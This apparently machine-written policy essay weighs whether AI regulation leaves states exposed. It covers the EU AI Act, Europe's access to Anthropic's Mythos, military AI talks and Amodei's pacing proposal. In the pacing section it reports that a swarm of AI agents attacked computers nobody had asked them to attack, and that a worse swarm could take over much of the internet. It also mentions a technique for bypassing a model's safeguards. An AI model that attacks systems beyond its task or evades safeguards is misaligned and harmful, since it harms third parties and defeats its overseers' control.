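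The strictest duties for model developers concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, presumes that a model is capable enough for this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion). The European Commission can also add a model below this threshold because of its capabilities or impact. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, developers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand access to a model for testing, request its withdrawal from the market, or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

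These duties take staff and time, but they don't limit how much compute a developer may use. The Commission could also require safeguards that make a released model less useful for some tasks. Enforcement may be light at first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the planned staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate for its work.

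### Defence and research before release

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. Recital 24 justifies it partly on the grounds that the Union's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and partly on the grounds that defence policy comes under public international law.

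The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption, so a company that sells one model to both a hospital and an army must still follow the Act when it sells to the hospital. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out that national security is also hard to separate in practice from public security, where the Act can apply.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory can therefore train and study a powerful model with few obligations beyond notifying the Commission. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers a model that a company uses in its own work but never sells.

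The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, contains a similar exemption (Council of Europe, 2024). The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) describes Article 3.2 as a blanket exemption for activities that protect national security, whoever carries them out. National defence is outside the convention, and governments discuss military AI in separate international talks.

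The convention requires little of companies either. The United States and its non-European allies won members the choice of applying its provisions to companies directly or taking other measures (Javadi, *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*). Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit the treaty's effect. Hoxtell also reports that EU officials negotiated knowing that compliance with the AI Act would satisfy the convention. The Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but a month later the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still showed no date for its entry into force in the Union. The convention is very unlikely to have weakened any state's defences so far.

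### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which include AI used for sensitive decisions such as hiring, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start date for the rules on sensitive decisions from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for those on products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so keeping to the old timetable would have made compliance much more expensive. The law also gave developers with generative AI already on the market four more months to start marking its output as artificial.

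The delay did not affect the duties of general-purpose model developers, which began in August 2025, though the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Act therefore has a very short record. European companies may have spent money preparing for the high-risk rules, but those rules have not yet kept any product off the market.

The amendment is also evidence on whether members could recover if the Act did prove harmful. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it was in force by late July 2026. Eight months is quick for European legislation but slow compared with the pace of AI development. Changing the law would also not give Europe the data centres and laboratories it lacks.

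### Europe's gap with the United States and China

On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, published a blueprint with figures showing how far Europe lags in AI. Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the United States produced 59 notable AI models and China 35, while Europe, including Britain, produced two. Europe attracted only 5 to 6% of the world's private investment in AI. By the end of 2026, two American data centre sites were expected to have more AI capacity than all of Europe. Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity is below 5%, according to ABC Color's *Von der Leyen recibe una hoja de ruta para impulsar la IA* (2026).

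Most of this gap must be older than the Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Data centres take years to plan and build, and Europe depends on foreign suppliers for much more than AI. The National's *'Making our own choices'* (2026) reports that non-EU companies provide over 80% of Europe's digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called this "the result of decades of decisions".

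Comparisons with Britain and China make it hard to believe that the Act is the main reason for Europe's weakness. Britain left the Union before the Act existed, and British companies need to follow it only when they do business in the Union. Yet Britain and the whole Union together produced just two notable models. China is a better comparison, because its developers produced 35 under a regime that, as Graylin and Rosenwasser describe, requires a security assessment before any public release. Neither comparison is clean, since Britain kept much of the Union's data protection law and China has a huge domestic market.

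A law can still discourage investment before it applies. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so investors had several years to worry about it, and some founders may have moved to America or never started a company. A count of companies complying with the Act would not capture that loss.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known argument that regulation holds Europe back. His report on European competitiveness appeared in September 2024, before any of the Act's duties applied. Computer Weekly's *EU acts to mend ailing AI competitiveness* describes a later speech in which he complained that European digital rules put precaution ahead of innovation. He put the added cost to companies of the data protection law alone at 20%.

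But Draghi attributed much of the problem to causes other than digital rules. He said that barriers between member states amounted to a 110% tariff on European companies, though this figure and the 20% measure different things and are not directly comparable. About €300 billion of European savings went abroad each year, partly because the Union's capital markets were fragmented, and energy was about three times as expensive as in the United States. A promising start-up therefore had to "stay small or move to the US". Repealing the AI Act would not change the internal barriers, the capital markets or the energy prices.

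Snabe's recommendations imply a similar diagnosis. Six of his ten initiatives are for particular sectors, and the other four cover models, governance, computing and chips. He wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, a chip design centre, and stronger frontier models for research and cybersecurity. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) lists simpler regulation as one of four conditions for success, along with data sharing, certification of models and targeted financing. Fakti.bg's *EU Has 18 Months to Catch Up with the US and China* reports his warning that Europe has only 12 to 18 months to speed up its use of AI.

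The computing target is very ambitious, because tripling Europe's share of a fast-growing total would mean building far faster than the United States and China. The proposals are only advice, and the Commission will not decide on its next steps until March 2027.

Snabe also proposes that every member state's army should be "AI-native". The Act would not prevent this, because it exempts purely military systems. The critics' best argument against the Act is that this exemption does not help much if the civilian rules have left Europe without a strong developer to supply the underlying models.

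### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

European governments soon experienced the effects of depending on a foreign developer. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it publicly. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

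Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, so organisations without early access risked losing time for repairs.

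No EU body was among the first recipients of Anthropic's Mythos model. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) names the British institute as the only one outside the United States. In May, Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Anthropic had refused EU regulators access. Three Japanese banks had reportedly obtained access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The Commission sent officials to San Francisco to argue for access. On 1 June it confirmed that Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

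The two sides were still negotiating terms when the US government intervened. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Mythos 5, a newer version, and Fable 5, a related model with stronger safeguards, released to the public three days earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

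TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* reports that Britain and the Union both lobbied for exemptions. Mythos 5 became available again to a small group of approved organisations at the end of June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the return of Fable 5 on 1 July. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after the original offer. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA would not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. The British institute did not get it either.

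The AI Act is a poor explanation for these events. The June order cut off countries with no comparable law, including Britain and Japan. Before that, access seems to have depended on Anthropic's choices and on relations with Washington.

The Act did not help the Union much either, at least at first. In April, CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* doubted that the law reached a model that was not on the European market, and thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research before release. A Commission spokesman quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* was more confident, saying that the Commission would secure access if necessary once its enforcement powers began in August. ENISA got access soon after they began, though the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with the company. The prospect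 of enforcement may still have strengthened the Union's bargaining position a little.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Europe depended on foreign companies for Mythos, and repealing the AI Act in June would not have restored any European user's access. Critics can reply that lighter regulation over the previous decade might have given Europe a company like Anthropic. That is possible, but this criticism extends well beyond the Act, and judging by Draghi's figures, cheaper energy and deeper capital markets would probably have mattered at least as much.

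The state that cut Europe off was its main ally and demanded nothing in return. A less friendly government could use the same control as a threat. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warned in November that reliance on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

China presents a different problem because many of its models are free to download. CEPS notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but the model's weights remained available on platforms such as Hugging Face. The Act thus does little to restrain Chinese developers, but it also leaves Europeans free to use their models. In its pessimistic scenario, CEPS imagines an open model as capable as Mythos within 18 months. It expects the main danger to come from less skilled attackers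 who could do serious damage, rather than from a coordinated attack by a state. Countries without an AI law would face the same danger.

European governments are trying to reduce their dependence on American suppliers. In June the Commission proposed rules that would require European software and hardware for critical public contracts, and it wants about €200 billion, mostly from private investors, for data centres by 2036. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that France's domestic intelligence agency is replacing the American data-analysis company Palantir with a French one, and that its German counterpart has also changed supplier. According to the paper, full technological independence is unachievable, and European governments will probably move sensitive security data to their own systems while businesses go on using American ones.

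Europe also has some leverage. The Netherlands makes the advanced lithography machines that chip factories need, and the German Marshall Fund paper argues that export controls on frontier AI cannot work without such allies. But withholding the machines would take months or years to affect the supply of American chips, whereas Anthropic began shutting off its models the day the order arrived.

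## Military AI rules without agreement among the main powers

The AI Act exempts armies, and no treaty specifically regulates their use of AI, though the general laws of war apply to weapons that use it. Governments have issued declarations, passed resolutions and negotiated slowly in Geneva, but the United States, China and Russia have each opposed or stayed out of some of these efforts. States that support the efforts have given up very little so far. For military AI, the claim that such rules leave states exposed is therefore mainly a prediction about rules that governments are still discussing.

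### The REAIM declarations

In 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each ended with a declaration that is not legally binding. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague, and more than 60 endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024.

The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, attracted less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration at the time, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). RSIS reported 40 signatories later that month, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not among them.

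The declaration asks for human oversight of military AI, thorough testing and risk assessment, and openness about how armies use AI in their decisions, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, which summarizes an article by Mark Tsagas, who teaches law at the University of East London. A signatory can still buy any weapon it likes, so signing could hardly weaken its army. Delegates quoted by Dawn instead attributed some countries' reluctance to sign joint agreements to tension between the United States and its European allies.

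States in similar danger made different choices. Ukraine signed while at war, and Pakistan signed although India did not. Finland signed soon after leaving the landmine convention. Poland and the three Baltic states left the convention for the same reason but did not sign.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly has voted repeatedly on military AI. Its resolutions are not binding, but the votes show which governments want rules. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, includes every member state and votes before the full Assembly does. The figures below come from United Nations records, Human Rights Watch (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

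| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Human control of nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |

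The opponents are few but include some of the main powers. Russia and India voted against the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, and China and Israel abstained. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's objection that the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The 2025 resolution restricted no weapons and mainly arranged a three-day discussion, which took place in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

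Regional groups have also called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué in Costa Rica, urging immediate negotiations. Caribbean governments made a similar declaration that September, and West African governments did so in April 2024. These texts commit governments to seek a treaty but do not require them to give up these weapons in the meantime.

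Few of these countries were likely to build advanced autonomous weapons anyway, just as few members of the nuclear-free zones had planned to build a bomb. Many worry at least as much about armed groups as about foreign armies. The Latin American meeting in a series of regional consultations held in 2025 also covered border security, policing and organised crime, according to Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report from a UN research institute.

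### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The main negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot selects the targets and decides when to attack them.

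A group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The report set out elements of a possible agreement but did not settle whether the agreement should be binding. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as a first step towards treaty talks.

The next step was a review conference in Geneva that November. A month earlier, 163 states in the First Committee had backed a call for negotiations, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open them. About 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of the three could block the proposal.

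Russia also objected to the European Union's speaking rights, and the delegates spent the week in informal sessions because they could not adopt an agenda. According to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They avoided the word "negotiate" and, at Russia's insistence, dropped a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The experts will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding.

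The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that commissioned Blagden's landmine study, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Some supporters of a treaty now talk of negotiating outside the convention. Canada and other governments did this in 1996, after talks under the same convention failed to ban landmines, and the Ottawa Convention followed a year later. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably not include the United States, Russia and Israel. Even a protocol agreed in Geneva could have partial coverage, because it would bind only the states that accept it.

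The Ukrainian site LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol. Yet the same government had suspended the landmine convention to defend itself. It may have judged that the rules under discussion would still let it use the weapons it needs, or that they would come too late to affect this war.

### Whether giving up the weapons helps an enemy

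At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted it. A government might want all armies to limit their use of AI but still fear that a rival would exploit its restraint. Tsagas thinks this fear stops governments from turning principles into rules.

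A rule that binds only some states is dangerous if a state that gave up autonomous weapons alone would fare worse than if it and its rival both had them. But if the weapons often hit the wrong target or start fights that nobody intended, a state might lose little by doing without them, even if its rival kept them.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It expected that Russia and China would not keep their promises, while the United States and its democratic allies would come under pressure to comply. Two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, argued in 2013 that autonomy enters weapons gradually, so it is hard to draw a line between legal and banned systems. An unclear line makes cheating easier and makes it harder for an honest government to know what it has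 given up.

Governments that oppose binding rules usually argue that the existing laws of war are adequate, and seldom say in public that they fear losing an advantage. But WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, says that the United States and Russia want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

Supporters of a treaty reply that autonomous weapons will endanger everyone if they spread. Before the Geneva conference, the UN human rights office warned that unless governments ban autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain them. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots jointly urged governments to act before armies come to depend on the weapons, and argued that machines could kill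 unlawfully with no one accountable.

These are serious reasons to want a treaty, but a government also needs to know how its army would fare against one that kept the banned weapons. That depends partly on what the treaty covers. Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. A state that joined such a treaty could keep its piloted drones, and probably its automatic defences against incoming missiles. It would give up only some military uses of AI, though the ones it gave up may become more valuable.

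### What drones have changed in Ukraine

The third step of the exposure claim is that an outsider can turn better AI into military power. The war in Ukraine provides the most relevant evidence, but most of it concerns cheap drones rather than AI. In July 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that drones accounted for most of that year's casualties in Ukraine. Deen cites an October 2026 New York Times report that drones had made tanks, armoured personnel carriers and helicopters largely obsolete at the front. People flew most of the drones. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, armies have used drones that choose their own targets only in select cases.

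AI has helped most against jamming. Both armies disrupt the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres of an attack. Software can then keep the drone flying towards a target the pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These battlefield estimates haven't been tested in a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would be valuable.

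An army may be able to get this improvement without the weapons that a treaty would ban. The pilot still selects the target, so on a natural reading, a drone with this guidance falls outside the definition used in Geneva for autonomous weapons. The wording of the definition could therefore matter more to an army than whether its government signs. A broader definition that covered any attack completed without a radio link would remove much of the benefit.

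There is less evidence on targeting software. In 2022 The Times of London reported that GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program that assigns targets to suitable guns nearby, had cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it from 20 minutes to one. Much of that gain came from sharing information faster, which does not require advanced AI.

None of these tools has produced a breakthrough on land. The largest advances and retreats of the war came in 2022, before either army had small attack drones in large numbers. Russia gained less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in each of 2024 and 2025. Drones make it dangerous to gather vehicles near the front, which mostly helps the defender. Minefields had a similar effect in 2023.

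Drones contributed to two important shifts in the war in Ukraine. Ukrainian sea drones helped drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea, which made it easier for Ukraine to export grain. In early 2025, Russian drones attacked the roads that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region and helped force them to withdraw. Human pilots controlled many of the Kursk drones through trailing fibre-optic cables, which gave Russia a cheap way to avoid jamming without AI.

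An army without drones would probably do very badly, though the war has not tested this, because both sides have drones and copy each other's improvements within months. But the main proposals would still allow piloted drones, and there is too little public evidence on fully autonomous ones to say how much an army would lose without them.

### Falling behind and being occupied

An army that lags in AI may lose more soldiers and equipment, and perhaps some territory. But better drones do little to reduce an occupier's risk of nuclear retaliation or of war with the occupied country's allies.

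Most of the states that signed the A Coruña declaration have this kind of protection. Twenty-four of the 45 belong to NATO, and Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea have their own defence treaties with the United States. Pakistan is outside both groups but has nuclear weapons. A binding rule on autonomous weapons would expose these states to occupation only if it weakened deterrence as well as their armies. Ukraine and Georgia have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally bound to fight for them, so a military disadvantage would be much more dangerous for them, and they would take the greatest risk under a treaty that applied the same rules to all its members.

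Deterrence has limits. A threat to use nuclear weapons over a small border area is hard to believe, as Miller argued about Ukraine, and an attacker with better drones might seize such an area quickly. The transatlantic tension that delegates described in A Coruña also makes American protection less certain. In the longer term, AI might help an attacker find the missile submarines or mobile launchers that deter it. A ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent this, because the attacker would be using AI for surveillance and data analysis.

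A state can coerce another more easily than it can occupy it. Deen reported that drone attacks in Ukraine had left about 80,000 households and businesses without heat in November 2026. A model such as Mythos could help an attacker do similar damage with a cyberattack. But years of attacks on power and heating have not made Ukraine surrender.

### The Trump-Xi understanding

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November 2026, after a US-China dialogue on AI in September. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

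No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA. By contrast, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the commitment. Without a text of the Shenzhen agreement, neither government can say exactly what the other promised.

Bessent's wording is vague. A single drone strike is presumably not a major operation, so both armies could keep developing drones that choose their own targets. "Involved" could mean that a general plans the attack, or only that an officer approves a machine's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Liao warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's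 recommendations. Tsagas similarly argues that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, can turn human approval into a formality.

Trump also announced on 20 November that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

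The understanding includes both leading AI powers, which the A Coruña declaration and the votes in New York did not bring together. It is unlikely to leave either of them exposed because it does not limit what they may build. Bessent said in an interview that it would not affect their competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November, four days before the interview, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

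## The 2026 proposal that democracies slow AI development together

The understanding between Trump and Xi does not limit how fast either country improves its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries slow down together, with help from their governments. Unlike the AI Act and the declarations on military AI, such a rule would deliberately hold back its members' capability, so the first step of the exposure claim would be true of it. Amodei accepts that slowing down for too long would be dangerous, but argues that the United States is far enough ahead of China to slow down for a while and stay in front.

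### The July letter and the September essay

Pacing means slowing gains in AI capability, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Employees of AI companies published an open letter about it at the end of July, according to ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face's. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and told the BBC that without a slowdown there was a strong chance "we could all die in the immediate future".

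Amodei's essay appeared within days and gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than they could from those of 2023.

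The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, much the same access as its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law could forbid such a deal between rivals, so governments would have to permit it.
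3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon backed the proposal, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. For the third step, Amodei would begin with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a mutual speed limit on recursive self-improvement (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

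The second step's rule would apply across the alliance but mostly restrict American companies, which build the leading models. Other democracies would matter more for the chips and chipmaking machines they can withhold from China.

### The White House Accord and the November sequel

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, not only for systems that far exceed human ability. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

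The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. Trump called it "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments (NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026)). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not limit how fast a company may improve its models, so it cannot have reduced the United States' lead.

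In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The last two would slow capability gains directly. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

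Even the first step has proved difficult. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi credits the companies with letting evaluators in but finds that they have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This also matters for the second step, because evaluators are the main way rival companies could trust one another to slow down.

### Losing to China

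Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the September essay. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. At the signing of the accord, he predicted that there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

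Amodei largely shares their fear. The September essay warns that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead. But Trump treats any narrowing of the US lead as a step towards defeat, while Amodei would accept a limited narrowing for the sake of safety.

If the first country to build some decisive system wins everything, Trump's caution makes sense even with a comfortable lead. Anthropic has rejected that picture. Its May policy paper, *2028* (2026), describes an ongoing contest with no finish line, in which a lead still brings large military and economic advantages. On that view, losing a few months of the lead would be damaging but not necessarily decisive.

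The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises the plan on different grounds, using a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. In one outcome, both players want to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Amodei's plan assumes that the laggard will sprint and tries to prevent this by restricting chips. But in the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and a shortage of chips does not persuade it to stop.

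By that reasoning, American companies should tell Beijing much more about their accidents. The September essay has, by the article's count, three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing such information with China. But the model's finding is about what a laggard wants to do, and a laggard without enough chips might be unable to sprint even if it wanted to.

### Beijing's objection and the September dialogue

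The Chinese government saw the proposal as a plan to hold China back. Officials in Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times, which Alberto quotes, accused the United States of trying to preserve its "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from making the rules.

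The Chinese complaint has some basis. Amodei wants to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" and to tighten restrictions on China's chips while American companies slow down. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States would slow only as far as it could without giving up its superiority. China also fears exposure. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. A plan that preserves this imbalance gives Beijing little reason to slow down in return.

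After Trump's summit with Xi in September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel could still be useful if a swarm like OpenAI's attacked computers in the other country, because a prompt explanation might stop that country's government from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack. Amodei welcomed the agreement, but it does not oblige either country to slow down, and it would not show American officials how quickly Chinese laboratories are advancing.

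### The case for a wider coalition

In an essay in June, Amodei proposed that democracies coordinate their regulation, share chips with trusted partners and deny them to adversaries. Jordan Ryan replied in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), published by the Toda Institute, a peace research organisation. He thinks a group of democracies is too small.

Ryan objects that the dangers would extend beyond the coalition's borders. A biological weapon designed with AI could kill people in any country, and poorer states with weak health systems and cyber defences may be the most exposed. Rules also need verification where the danger arises, including in countries the members do not trust. States that had no part in writing the rules are less likely to obey them. In the nuclear age, governments formed alliances, but they also designed the NPT and international inspections for rivals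 as well as friends.

Ryan himself raises the best counterargument, which is that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, after a decade of work. He takes this as a reason to start early, and wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.

The September essay partly answers Ryan by also proposing talks with authoritarian states. It calls for faster action than the United Nations is likely to manage, because Amodei fears serious damage within a year. But the point about visibility applies especially to pacing, because members who cannot see how fast an outsider is advancing will not know how much of their lead is left.

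### Keeping the lead through chip controls

Amodei answers the claim that such rules leave democracies exposed by proposing to slow the country outside them as well, restricting its access to chips and its ability to copy others' work. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. American rules prevent Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, although Washington approved sales of the less advanced H200 in January 2026. The United States and the Netherlands also block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and since December 2024 the United States has banned sales of the fast memory that AI chips need.

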